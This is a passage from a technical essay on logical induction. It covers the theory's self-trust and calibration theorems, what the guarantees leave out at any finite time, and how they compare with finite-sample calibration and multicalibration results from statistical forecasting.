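### Trust in later prices

In ordinary probability theory, a person's present probability for a claim equals the probability they expect, on average, to have after seeing new evidence. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should be convinced today. Logical inductors have a similar property, although their probabilities change because of further computation and new proofs.

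To state it, Garrabrant and colleagues need the inductor's expected value for a number it has not yet calculated, such as its own price for a sentence on a later day. They define this expected value as today's price for a set of shares. Suppose there are ten shares, and each pays 10 cents if the later price is above its threshold. The thresholds are 0, 10 cents, 20 cents, and so on up to 90 cents. If the later price is 65 cents, seven shares pay and the set is worth 70 cents. With more shares of smaller value, the payout comes as close to the later price as one likes, and the definition uses n shares on day n.

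Let f(n) be a day after day n, such as day 2n or day 2^n, that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n, the difference between P_n(φ_n) and the inductor's day-n expectation of P_f(n)(φ_n) tends to 0. If the inductor gives equal probability to later prices of 30 and 90 cents, today's price should be about 60 cents.

If this failed, a trader could profit from the difference. Suppose a share of φ_n costs 50 cents today, while a set of tickets on its later price costs 60. The trader buys the share, sells the tickets and has 10 cents left over. On day f(n), it sells the share at that day's price, which covers what it owes on the tickets, apart from a small rounding error.

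The self-trust theorem adds a condition on what the later price will be. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

The inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on it later giving φ a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low. This limits the probability it can give to a large change in its own probabilities. If it gives φ a probability of 10% today, it can give a probability of at most about 10.5% to a later rise above 95%, because today's probability for φ must be at least about 95% of the probability of that rise. The theorem covers efficiently computable sequences of sentences, and the threshold, 95% in this example, may change from day to day with the inductor's probabilities. The theorem relates the inductor's probabilities on one day to each other, and does not guarantee that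 the later probability will be right about any given sentence.

An inductor should not trust its later prices completely, because of self-referential sentences. Let φ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ_n is false, so the price of "φ_n is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" tends to 0. Complete trust would require the inductor to give φ_n a probability of at least 50% conditional on such a later price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the theorem with a gradual threshold at p, so that a later price just above p counts only partly. The inductor gives φ_n a very low probability conditional on its later price being exactly 50 cents, but a probability of about 50% conditional on that price being extremely close to 50 cents.

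## In what sense are its probabilities calibrated?

A logical inductor is calibrated in the long run on questions that its theory settles. Suppose a sequence has one sentence for each day, and the inductor gives infinitely many of these sentences a probability of about 80% on their day. If the proportion of true sentences among those converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often, but it may be far from 80% most of the time.

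Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems of this kind, all about an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., each of which the theory proves or refutes. Let p_n be the price of φ_n on day n, and let t_n be 1 if the theory proves φ_n and 0 if it refutes φ_n.

### Calibration within a price range

The simple calibration theorem covers the sentences whose price on their day is in some range, such as 79 to 81 cents. Each day gets a weight w_n, which is 0 if the price is outside the range, 1 if it is well inside, and something in between near the edges. The weighted proportion of true sentences up to day n is

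(w_1 t_1 + ... + w_n t_n) / (w_1 + ... + w_n).

If the weights add up to infinity, this proportion has a limit point between 0.79 and 0.81. A limit point is a value that the proportion comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. If the proportion converges, its limit is in that range.

Calibration alone is a weak property because a forecaster can fake it. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 80% to 100 claims, and only 60 are true. It can then give 80% to another 100 claims that it knows to be true. Now 160 of its 200 claims at 80% are true, so it is perfectly calibrated, although it has made its answers worse.

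### Unbiasedness on selected sentences

To rule out such tricks, one can check the forecasts on other selections of sentences too. For any weights between 0 and 1, the bias up to day n is the average difference between price and truth:

B_n = (w_1(p_1 − t_1) + ... + w_n(p_n − t_n)) / (w_1 + ... + w_n).

If an efficient rule picks out the claims that the forecaster knew to be true, weights based on that rule show a bias of −0.2. By the recurring unbiasedness theorem, a logical inductor's bias B_n has 0 as a limit point for every permitted choice of weights, and converges to 0 if it converges at all. Simple calibration is the special case in which the weights pick out claims whose prices fall in a given range.

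The weights must add up to infinity, so that they select infinitely many sentences or parts of sentences. They must also be computable from the prices: an efficient program must write down a formula for w_n whose value varies continuously with the prices up to day n. A trader's orders must be given by formulas of the same kind, so a trader can buy w_n shares of φ_n and profit if the selected sentences are underpriced.

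Without these conditions, the theorem would be false. If the weights could depend on truth values that no efficient program can find, they could select only the true sentences, and every price below $1 would count as too low. If the weights could change abruptly with the price, the theorem would fail for self-referential sentences such as χ_n, "the price of χ_n on day n is below 80 cents", whose price on day n tends to 80 cents. A rule that selects only the days with a price below 80 cents would pick only true sentences, with a bias near −0.2, while a rule that selects the other days would pick only false ones, with a bias near +0.8. At least one of these rules selects infinitely many days, so no market could pass both tests.

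The proof of recurring unbiasedness uses traders that buy very small amounts over a long time. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the bias stays below −0.1 from some day on. A trader that starts on day 99 buys 1/2,000 of a share each day for 2,000 days. By day 2,098, the truth values of all the sentences so far exceed their prices by more than $209 in total. The first 98 days can account for at most $98 of this, so the sentences the trader bought were underpriced by more than $111 in total. Holding 1/2,000 of a share of each, the trader makes more than 5 cents and never risks more than $1. A trader that waits for these sentences to be settled before starting another round can repeat this forever, so it exploits the market.

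The bias therefore cannot stay below any fixed negative number and, by the same argument with sales, cannot stay above any fixed positive number. As the total weight grows, each new sentence changes the average less, so the bias can't keep jumping over 0 without coming close to it. But the trader makes a sure profit only if the bias is still negative when the round ends, so the argument can fail for a bias that keeps changing sign.

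### A bias that keeps swinging

Suppose every sentence costs 50 cents on its day, and the sentences come in blocks, each four times as long as the one before. In odd-numbered blocks 40% of the sentences are true, for a bias of +0.1, and in even-numbered blocks 60% are true, for a bias of −0.1. The table uses a bias of exactly +0.1 or −0.1 for every day.

| Block | Days in block | Bias in block | Day when running average is 0 | Last day | Running average on last day |
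|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.1 | none | 1 | +0.100 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.1 | 2 | 5 | −0.060 |
| 3 | 16 | +0.1 | 8 | 21 | +0.062 |
| 4 | 64 | −0.1 | 34 | 85 | −0.060 |
| 5 | 256 | +0.1 | 136 | 341 | +0.060 |
| 6 | 1,024 | −0.1 | 546 | 1,365 | −0.060 |

The running average returns to 0 about a fifth of the way through each block, so 0 is a limit point, but the average does not converge to it. At the end of a block, that block makes up about three quarters of all the days so far, and the average is about 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.06 in size, with the sign of the latest block. In the long run, the average is within 0.01 of zero on only about 11% of days.

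A logical inductor could not show exactly this pattern, because the blocks alternate predictably. An efficient program can calculate which block a day belongs to, then give weight 1 to days in odd-numbered blocks and 0 to the rest. With those weights the bias would stay at +0.1, which contradicts recurring unbiasedness.

The swings can happen if nobody can efficiently predict the sign of each block and the deductive process settles the sentences only after the block has ended. For example, a very late digit of pi might determine whether 40% or 60% of the sentences in a block are true. The running average would then swing irregularly, crossing zero whenever the sign changed and ending each block between 0.05 and 0.1 away from zero.

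Garrabrant and colleagues give a more extreme example with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Every sentence in the kth cluster states that the same digit of pi is even, and the position of that digit grows extremely fast with k. A reasoner that cannot predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But at the end of a true cluster, more than 90% of all the sentences so far are true, and at the end of a false one, fewer than 10% are. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated almost all the time, even though its probabilities are as good as they can be.

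Garrabrant and colleagues reject checking conditional probabilities to correct for this. Such a check might help because the first sentence in a cluster determines all the others, but they argue that people usually want the probability of a sentence itself. Calculating that for the 31st sentence from conditional probabilities would require combining about a billion cases, one for each combination of truth values of the first 30 sentences, and small errors in the cases would add up.

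### Why delay weakens the guarantee

If answers arrive quickly enough, the bias does converge to 0. The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback applies to an increasing series of days f(1), f(2), f(3), ... and to weights that are 0 on all other days and meet the conditions for recurring unbiasedness. A program must be able to compute f(k) in time polynomial in f(k), and to decide whether the sentence for day f(k) is true in time proportional to f(k + 1). An efficient trader can then compute whether each selected sentence is true by the time the next one comes up.

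The trader in the proof starts with $1 and always bets a fixed fraction of the money it has. Suppose the selected sentences cost 50 cents and 60% of them are true. If the trader spends 5% of its money on each sentence, a true one multiplies its money by 1.05 and a false one by 0.95. After 100 sentences it has about $2.40, and after 1,000 it has more than $6,000. It can never lose more than its original dollar.

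This trader also profits from a bias that fluctuates. Its wealth depends on the total weight so far and the running average. If the average keeps returning to −0.1, the trader is richer at each return than at the last, because the total weight has grown. Its gains are therefore unlimited, even if it loses most of its money between returns.

The trader sells each share when the next selected sentence comes up. By then the share's price is close to $1 or $0, even if the deductive process has not yet settled the sentence, because a logical inductor learns the results of computations that an efficient trader can carry out.

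With long delays, a trader cannot use this strategy on every sentence. It would have more and more bets open at once, and its possible losses would have no limit, like those of the trader who bought every pair of claims in the earlier example. If it spends only $1 on each block of the swinging pattern, it gains about 20 cents in the blocks where 60% of the sentences are true and loses about 20 cents in the others. These gains and losses roughly cancel because it cannot tell which blocks to buy in.

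The feedback theorem therefore covers only sentences that are far apart. If it takes about 2^n steps to find out whether φ_n is true, the selected days might be 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the number of the next day would have almost 20,000 digits. Other series the theorem covers, such as one that starts on day 3, are about as sparse. The theorem adds little where gaps are short. If each selected day were at most the square of the previous one, polynomial-time traders could work out the selected truth values in time to bet on them, and the prices would already tend to $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones.

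The theorem can also show how often the sentences χ_n are true. Running the market's own program up to day n determines whether χ_n is true. If the selected days are far enough apart to finish this computation between them, the bias on those days tends to 0. Since the price tends to 80 cents, the proportion of true sentences among the selected χ_n tends to 80%. In the long run, the market's price is therefore below 80 cents on 80% of those days, although no efficient trader can predict which ones.

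### The digits of pi

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies gives the price of each sentence on its day, rather than an average over many days. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to p for every permitted choice of weights. In other words, no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a group of sentences with a different long-run frequency of truth. The theorem states that if a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then

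P_n(φ_n) → p as n grows.

Let φ_n be the claim that the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that this sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10%. If the price of φ_n fell below 8 cents on day n infinitely often, a patient trader could keep buying at such prices while holding only one unsettled share at a time. The days on which it buys form a permitted selection, so about 10% of its shares pay $1. The trader makes at least 2 cents a share on average, or about $20 after 1,000 shares, and so exploits the market. If the price rose above 12 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell in the same way. The price of φ_n on day n must therefore tend to 10 cents as n grows. The price of each φ_n later moves to $0 or $1, when the deductive process has worked out the digit.

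Provability induction is the special case with frequency 1, since every selection from a sequence of theorems contains only true sentences.

The sentences must concern digits far enough out. Known methods compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n tends to $0 or $1. The price is near 10 cents only on much earlier days, when there isn't yet time to compute the digit. This is why the example uses the 10^n-th digit. Garrabrant and colleagues take their digit positions from the Ackermann function, which in its usual form starts with 3, 7 and 61 and has a fourth value too large to write out.

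The assumption that these digits are pseudorandom is strong. Nobody has proved even that 7s make up 10% of all the digits of pi. A proof of that would not establish the assumption, because the 10^n-th digits are only a tiny part of the expansion and could have a different frequency of 7s. Pseudorandomness also requires the frequency to be 10% in every selection an efficient rule can make from these digits.

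If a polynomial-time program could compute the 10^n-th digit, the assumption would be false. A trader could use the program to buy the true sentences and sell the false ones, so a logical inductor's prices would tend to $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. This would happen even if nobody had discovered the program, because the logical induction criterion covers every efficient trader.

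Suppose a less powerful program marks a tenth of the positions, and 30% of the marked digits are 7s. If 7s make up 10% of all the digits, they make up about 7.8% of the unmarked ones. If no efficient rule can improve on these figures, the price tends to 30 cents for marked positions and 7.8 cents for unmarked ones. This follows from a more general version of the theorem, in which the right probability may change from day to day and depend on the market's prices.

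Digits can be pseudorandom even if an exponential-time program can find them, because the assumption covers only efficiently computable weights. But if a logical inductor is built to withstand exponential-time traders, its prices may reveal the digits to an efficient rule, and the digits would then not be pseudorandom for that market.

#### Patient weights

The clusters do not have a limiting frequency of truth, so they are not pseudorandom in this sense. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version that tests the sequence with fewer choices of weights. They fix a function f, where f(n) is a later day than n, and call weights patient if the total weight from day n to day f(n) never exceeds some constant. If the cluster containing φ_n always ends by day f(n), the total patient weight on each cluster is limited, however many sentences the cluster contains.

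With patient weights, the clusters behave like a series of coin tosses, each with limited weight. If no efficient method predicts the digits that determine the clusters, the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to 50% for all patient weights. By the theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n then tends to 50 cents. The trader in the proof limits how many shares it holds that are unsettled or were bought too recently, so its purchases are patient and the hypothesis applies to them.

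A logical inductor therefore gives the right probability to each new sentence in the clusters, while the running average of its errors keeps swinging by at least 0.4 in either direction. If many of the questions had correlated answers that arrived late, a bad calibration record does not show that the probabilities were wrong.

### Forecasting with unbounded delays

Statistical forecasting has the same problem. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study a predictor that observes the results of small computations and has to predict the results of much larger ones. For example, it might watch many short runs of a physics simulator and then predict where a ball will end up in a large environment. They mostly assume that the outcomes are random, so that the right probabilities are well defined, and study how a predictor can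 find the best forecaster in a given pool.

The usual measure is regret, a forecaster's total loss minus that of the best forecaster in the pool. A good learning method normally makes the regret per prediction tend to 0. The paper shows that this can be impossible when the delays in learning outcomes keep growing. In its example, forecasters predict a fair coin once, a second coin 10 times, a third 100 times and so on, and learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

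The best forecast is always 50%, which loses 0.25 each time. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty loses 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. After four coins, each forecaster has made 1,111 predictions, and the 50% forecaster has lost about 278. If the fourth coin landed heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, which happens if the first three all landed tails. The gambler does worse on average but is ahead whenever the latest coin landed heads, which is about half the time.

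If the pool also contains a gambler who always forecasts tails, no method can make its average regret tend to 0. A method that gives heads an average probability of 50% or less falls behind the first gambler by at least 0.15 per prediction if the coin lands heads. A method that gives heads an average probability of 50% or more falls behind the second gambler by at least as much if the coin lands tails. To avoid this, the method would have to give the side that lands up an average probability above 50% for every coin.

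One could give later predictions less weight so that each coin counts about equally. This works if each coin is repeated 10 times as often as the last, but fails if the kth coin is repeated 10^(10^k) times. One could design a weighting for each environment, but would have to know the delays in advance.

The paper's own algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters on a sparse set of questions instead. For each pair of forecasters, it takes a question on which their forecasts differ by more than some margin, waits for the answer, then takes the next such question. In the coin example, each coin counts at most once. EvOp scores each forecaster on its worst comparison with any other, penalizes forecasters late in the list, and copies the one with the best score. Each comparison includes a small allowance for the forecaster being scored, so a rival with a lucky start has to keep winning.

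Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if some forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, and the answers to those predictions eventually arrive, then EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's. They also bound how long this takes for a finite pool whose members all keep disagreeing, though they say that calling such bounds "weak" is an understatement. The bound applies a fast-growing function repeatedly, and halving the permitted chance of failure adds more rounds. If feedback on question n takes about 2^n days, the bound grows roughly like 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on.

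EvOp has no guarantee if the best forecaster in the pool is slightly wrong. There is also no reason to expect its probabilities for related statements to fit together, for example that its probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to about 1. The paper leaves open how to apply the result to computations. Their outcomes are not random, so this requires a definition of randomness relative to forecasters with limited resources. The theorem on patient weights in *Logical Induction* uses such a definition. It keeps EvOp's method of judging forecasts on well-separated questions, and a logical inductor's prices also reflect logical relations between statements.

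### Questions that are never settled

These calibration theorems compare prices with what the theory proves, so none of them applies to individual sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute. This excludes, for example, the sequence of all claims of the form "the nth program halts", but not the claims "the nth program halts within 10^n steps", which are all decidable.

The calibration theorems do not guarantee that a logical inductor's probabilities for undecidable sentences are calibrated to whether those sentences are true of the ordinary whole numbers. For example, given a sequence of consistent theories that are all stronger than Peano arithmetic, the claims that they are consistent are all true, but Peano arithmetic proves none of them. If a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic priced these claims at 60 cents on average, the theorems would not rule this out. If a trader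 kept buying the claims, there would always be a plausible world in which they are all false, so its possible losses would have no limit. Because Peano arithmetic never decides the claims, the trader could never use its winnings to cover new bets.

A weaker form of calibration holds for combinations of undecidable sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove versions of the unbiasedness and pseudorandomness theorems for sums of shares that have the same value in every world consistent with the theory, even if the individual shares do not. Let X_n be the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7, and let Y_n be the claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the same digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, the theory can settle neither claim, but one share of each is worth $1 in total. If it is not a 7, both shares are worthless. If these digits are pseudorandom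 with frequency 10%, the prices of X_n and Y_n on day n add up to about 10 cents for large n. The calibration theorems do not determine how the 10 cents is split between them.

Only the guarantees of limit coherence and non-dogmatism apply to a single undecidable sentence, so a limit price of 70% does not mean that about 70% of undecidable sentences with that price are true.

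## What do the guarantees leave out at any finite time?

The theorems about logical inductors describe limits and infinite sequences, but anyone who uses a predictor gets only finitely many answers from it. Whatever those answers are, some logical inductor would have given the same ones.

### Any finite record is allowed

Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, as in the earlier example of day 23, leaves it a logical inductor. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues show how to adapt a trader from one market to another. Suppose two markets differ only on the first 100 days, and a trader exploits the first market. The same strategy might fail in the second, because its orders may depend on old prices. For example, the number of shares it buys each day may equal the price of some sentence on day 1. The proof therefore gives a new trader a table of the first market's early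 prices, to use wherever the strategy refers to them. From day 101 on, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their net worths never differ by more than a fixed amount. Because the first trader has limited losses and unlimited possible gains, so does the second.

A logical inductor could give every claim a probability of 0 on each of its first 3.2 billion days, which is about a century if each day lasts one second. Knowing that a predictor meets the criterion is therefore no help in deciding whether to believe its answer to one question today. The predictor may even be certain of something false. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that is temporarily certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four.

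The algorithm in *Logical Induction* does more than the criterion requires. It sets prices so that the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars is ahead by at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars on any day. This limits some kinds of mistake. Suppose trader k buys shares in a sequence of theorems whenever they cost less than 95 cents, and holds one unsettled share at a time. A budget of $1 is enough, and each share earns at least 5 cents, so the trader can buy at most about 60 × 2^(k+1) shares. That is 960 shares for trader 3, but about 1.5 × 10^32 for trader 100. The bound also doesn't cover underpriced theorems that come up while the trader waits for its current share to pay out.

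### No usable rate

Provability induction gives no bound on how long a logical inductor takes to learn a pattern. Even for one theorem at a time, no program can calculate in every case when the price will come within a cent of $1 and stay there. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by showing that such a program could be used to decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. To find out whether a sentence is a theorem, one could run two searches at once:

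1. The first looks for a proof of the sentence.
2. The second looks for a margin and a later day on which the price is not within that margin of $1.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps its limit price below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches always finishes, so running both would decide whether the sentence is a theorem. No method can do this for every sentence of a theory that can describe computations.

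This argument doesn't rule out useful convergence rates for narrower classes of sentences, such as claims about what a program outputs within a stated number of steps. But Garrabrant and colleagues don't provide any, and they describe their bounds as poor.

The missing rates matter most for a rare question where one error could do serious harm. Suppose an engineer asks, once, whether a control program can ever open a certain valve at the wrong time. The theorems apply to infinite sequences of questions, and this one may be among the finitely many exceptions. Good calibration would not be enough either, since a predictor that gives 99.9% to 1,000 safety claims, of which 999 are true, is perfectly calibrated even if the false one is the only claim that matters. Nothing in the market makes its price for that claim more accurate, because a share in a true claim pays $1 however harmful a mistake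 would be.

The unbiasedness theorems apply to questions like the engineer's as a group if such questions keep arising, an efficient rule can recognise them, and the theory settles them. The theorems don't cover the engineer's single question, so it is safer to look for a proof or finish the computation.

Garrabrant and colleagues respond to the general complaint by saying that they did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's method of prediction, which no program can carry out, but whose idea of consulting many experts and favouring those that are accurate and simple is common in machine learning. This is a fair defence of the criterion as theory. But Mercier and colleagues' objection to probabilities that are computable only in the limit also applies here, because a user who doesn't know the rate of convergence can't tell whether the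 current probability is reliable.

### The list of traders as a prior

The algorithm works with the traders listed in any order, but moving a trader from place 100 to place 3 multiplies its weight by 2^97, or about 1.6 × 10^29. The order therefore acts like a Bayesian prior by determining which patterns affect prices early. The criterion does not specify which order to use.

The effect of the order eventually disappears for sentences that the theory settles, because every logical inductor's prices converge to $1 for theorems and $0 for refuted sentences. But two logical inductors can disagree forever about a sentence that the theory leaves open. Suppose the symbol b_1 appears in none of the theory's axioms, and one inductor's price for it converges to 30 cents. Swapping b_1 and "not b_1" everywhere, both in the market and in the deductive process's list, gives another logical inductor for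 the same theory, whose price for b_1 converges to 70 cents.

A defender can say that every method of learning needs starting assumptions. Solomonoff's method, for example, depends on a choice of universal computer, which determines which programs count as short. Listing the traders with the shortest programs first seems less arbitrary than listing them in a random order. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their lower bounds on limit prices hold for any choice of universal computer, and that changing it affects only the constant. On any particular day, however, a constant of 10^29 can matter more than everything the market has learned.

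### What to think about next

Logical induction does not provide what Savage asked for, a theory of probability that accounts for the resources that thinking uses. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not "think about what to think about". If an engineer had an hour to check a load calculation, the algorithm would spend that hour on whatever sentences its traders happened to bet on, whether or not they helped with the calculation.

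They suggest that a separate program could make these choices. If it were working on Goldbach's conjecture, it could use a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which other mathematical facts are probably related, and sometimes train the inductor further when that seemed the best use of its time. They call these ideas "purely speculative".

The guarantees also leave out where new theories come from. Before Einstein, astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory did not fully explain the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit. General relativity did, and physicists counted this old fact as strong evidence for it. An ideal Bayesian could not have counted an old fact as new evidence, because it would have considered every hypothesis from the start and used the evidence as soon as it arrived. A logical inductor is a little more like the physicists, since new traders keep joining the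 market and may find patterns in old data. But the algorithm finds these traders by going through every possible program, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this explains little about how to invent a good theory.

### Conditioning on false statements

Mathematicians often ask what would follow if some claim were true, and sometimes the claim turns out to be false. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if the theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves that lack modularity, a technical property that all elliptic curves were conjectured to have. Now that the theorem has been proved, the strict logical answer is that anything would follow, because a contradiction implies everything, but the earlier answer still seems better.

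If the theory refutes B, the prices of "A and B" and of B both tend to 0, but their ratio, the conditional price of A given B, could move in any way. Suppose B costs 0.1 cents and "A and B" costs 0.09 cents, so the conditional price is 90%. Later they might cost 0.001 and 0.0001 cents, which gives 10%, even though both prices are converging to 0 as they should.

Traders cannot correct a bad ratio of this kind. To bet on A given B at 90%, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.9 shares of B, at no net cost. If B is false, both positions are worth nothing. So once the deductive process has refuted B, the bet is worth zero in every plausible world, however unreasonable the 90% was.

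The theorem on conditioning states that the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the theory with B added. If the theory refutes B, however, the theorem would hold even if the conditional prices were random numbers. The enlarged theory is then inconsistent, so from some day on it has no plausible worlds. A trader's possible net worths come only from the days before that, so they have an upper limit, which means that no trader can exploit any market over an inconsistent theory.

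The problem does not affect every false statement. Peano arithmetic cannot refute the claim that it is inconsistent, so conditioning on that claim gives a logical inductor over a consistent theory, with all the usual guarantees. For refutable claims, Garrabrant and colleagues hope, but have not proved, that the conditional prices are reasonable before the refutation is found, especially if finding it takes a long time. Until then, the market has to allow for worlds in which the claim is true.

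They also explain why the problem matters for decisions. Suppose a program chooses between two actions by asking what would happen if it took each one. If the program is deterministic, which action it takes is a mathematical fact, so at least one of its questions starts from a false mathematical statement.

### Calibration after a finite number of forecasts

Research on statistical forecasting shows what a guarantee for a finite number of questions could look like. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998) studied a game in which a forecaster gives T probabilities, one at a time, and learns after each one whether the event happened. An adversary chooses each outcome knowing all the earlier forecasts and outcomes but not the current forecast, which the forecaster can pick at random.

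Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, define the calibration error after T rounds as

the sum, over all forecast values p, of |m(p) − p × n(p)|,

where n(p) is the number of times the forecaster said p, and m(p) is the number of those times that the event happened. If the forecaster says 80% a hundred times and the event happens 70 times, this adds 10 to the error. Foster and Vohra found an algorithm whose expected error is at most a constant times T^(2/3), whatever the adversary does.

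*Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) explains where the exponent 2/3 comes from, using a later version of the algorithm. The forecaster uses only m evenly spaced probabilities. Rounding to these values adds an error of about T/m, and controlling the errors at the m values leaves about √(mT). With a million forecasts and 10 values, these terms are 100,000 and about 3,000. With 1,000 values, they are 1,000 and about 32,000. The best choice is about 100 values, where both terms are 10,000, or T^(2/3).

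This bound stood for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues improved it to T^(2/3−ε), for some constant ε above 0, by studying a simpler game with plus and minus signs in a row of cells. Roughly, each cell stands for a forecast value, and its sign shows whether past forecasts of that value were too high or too low. Suppose events now happen 60% of the time. If earlier forecasts of 50% were too high, the forecaster can say 50% again and the new errors will cancel the old ones. If they were too low, saying 50% again adds to the error. The adversary tries to leave as many signs as possible at the end, and the forecaster tries to remove them. Dagan and colleagues proved that a good strategy for removing signs gives a good forecasting algorithm. Making that algorithm efficient was not straightforward, but the 2026 paper claims to have done it.

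Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than T^0.54389. The table ignores constant factors, so it shows only the rough scale of this lower bound and of Foster and Vohra's bound.

| Forecasts | Foster and Vohra's bound | Bound per forecast | Lower limit per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |
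| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 percentage point | 0.18 percentage points |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1 percentage points | 0.008 percentage points |

Logical induction offers no comparable figures, but this kind of guarantee does not rule out a bad forecast on the engineer's question either. If a forecaster says 99% on 20 occasions and is wrong every time, its error grows by only about 20, which is small against a bound of 10,000. The guarantee also does not cover events that depend on their own forecasts, like those in Dawid's counterexample, because the adversary has to choose without seeing the current forecast.

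### A limited list of tests

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. For claims about programs, the groups might include programs with nested loops and programs longer than 1,000 lines. Multicalibration is a finite counterpart of the unbiasedness theorems for logical inductors, which cover every selection that an efficient rule can make, but only in the long run. It limits the error within each group to a stated amount, but only for a chosen list of groups and only at forecast values where a group has enough questions.

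A predictor can achieve it by repeatedly correcting its forecasts. Suppose it starts by giving every claim 50%, so its average squared error is 0.25. It then looks for claims in the same group, with the same forecast, that make up at least 5% of all claims and whose proportion of true claims differs from the forecast by at least 10 percentage points. Changing those forecasts to the observed proportion reduces the average squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.1², or 0.0005. Since the error can't fall below 0, the predictor can make at most 500 corrections.

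This calculation assumes that the predictor knows the true proportions. In practice, it has to estimate them from a sample of settled claims. For 1,000 tests on fixed forecasts, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 2,440 random settled claims per test are enough to give a 99% chance that every estimate is within 5 percentage points of the truth. For a million tests, about 3,820 per test are enough. The predictor can therefore check many tests, as long as each one covers enough claims.

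Outcome indistinguishability, introduced by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2021, states a similar idea in terms of simulated answers. Let x be a randomly chosen question, y its true answer, and y' a simulated answer that is "yes" with the probability the predictor gave. For every test A on a chosen list, the predictor must satisfy

|P(A accepts x and y) − P(A accepts x and y')| ≤ ε.

No test on the list can then distinguish the true answers from the simulated ones by more than ε. If the tests also take the predicted probability as input, the requirement is essentially the same as multicalibration. The answers need not be random, so the definition applies to mathematical questions.

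This guarantee can also miss errors on a rare kind of question. Suppose a predictor gives every whole number near 10^100 a probability of 1/230 of being prime. One test accepts if the number is even and the answer is "prime". It never accepts a true answer, but it accepts a simulated one about 0.22% of the time. If ε is 0.1%, the predictor fails and has to lower its probabilities for even numbers. A similar test for numbers divisible by 101 would accept a simulated answer only 0.004% of the time, so the predictor would pass even though it gives all those numbers the wrong probability.

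### Where the answers would come from

These finite guarantees all depend on known answers. Foster and Vohra's forecaster learns each outcome before making its next forecast. It can handle a fixed delay by running several copies of its algorithm in turn. If answers arrive 999 rounds late, 1,000 copies can each handle 1,000 of a million questions. Ignoring constants, each copy has a total error of at most 100, so the combined error is at most 100,000, or 10 percentage points per forecast instead of 1 without the delay. If the delay is as long as the whole series of questions, the bound no longer usefully limits the error.

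In their usual form, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability need a random sample of settled questions of the same kind as those the predictor will face. We can get such a sample for some mathematical questions. For example, we can test forecasts about what programs do in their first million steps by choosing programs at random and running them. But the results give no guarantee for forecasts about the first trillion steps, which may follow different patterns.

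Open conjectures are harder, since the ones mathematicians settle are not a random sample. They may be easier than the rest, or more likely to be true. Suppose a predictor gives 80% to 1,000 conjectures, and mathematicians settle 200 of them, of which 160 are true. The predictor looks perfectly calibrated so far. But depending on the other 800, the proportion of all 1,000 that are true could be anywhere from 16% to 96%.

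If the theory can neither prove nor refute a claim, waiting longer won't settle it. A stronger theory may settle it, as ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. One could then test the predictor's forecasts against the stronger theory's answers, but the test would be valid only for someone who accepts the extra axioms, and the stronger theory leaves other claims undecided.

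## What other accounts are there of belief under limited computation?

The test of a predictor in logical induction is an endless series of bets. In other accounts, the test is whether beliefs fit the reasoning done so far, how accurate guesses are on average, whether an estimate follows from stated arguments, or how much reward a reasoner's choices earn. Some of these accounts are more useful than logical induction for a single question today, but each involves a tradeoff.

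### Coherence with what one has worked out

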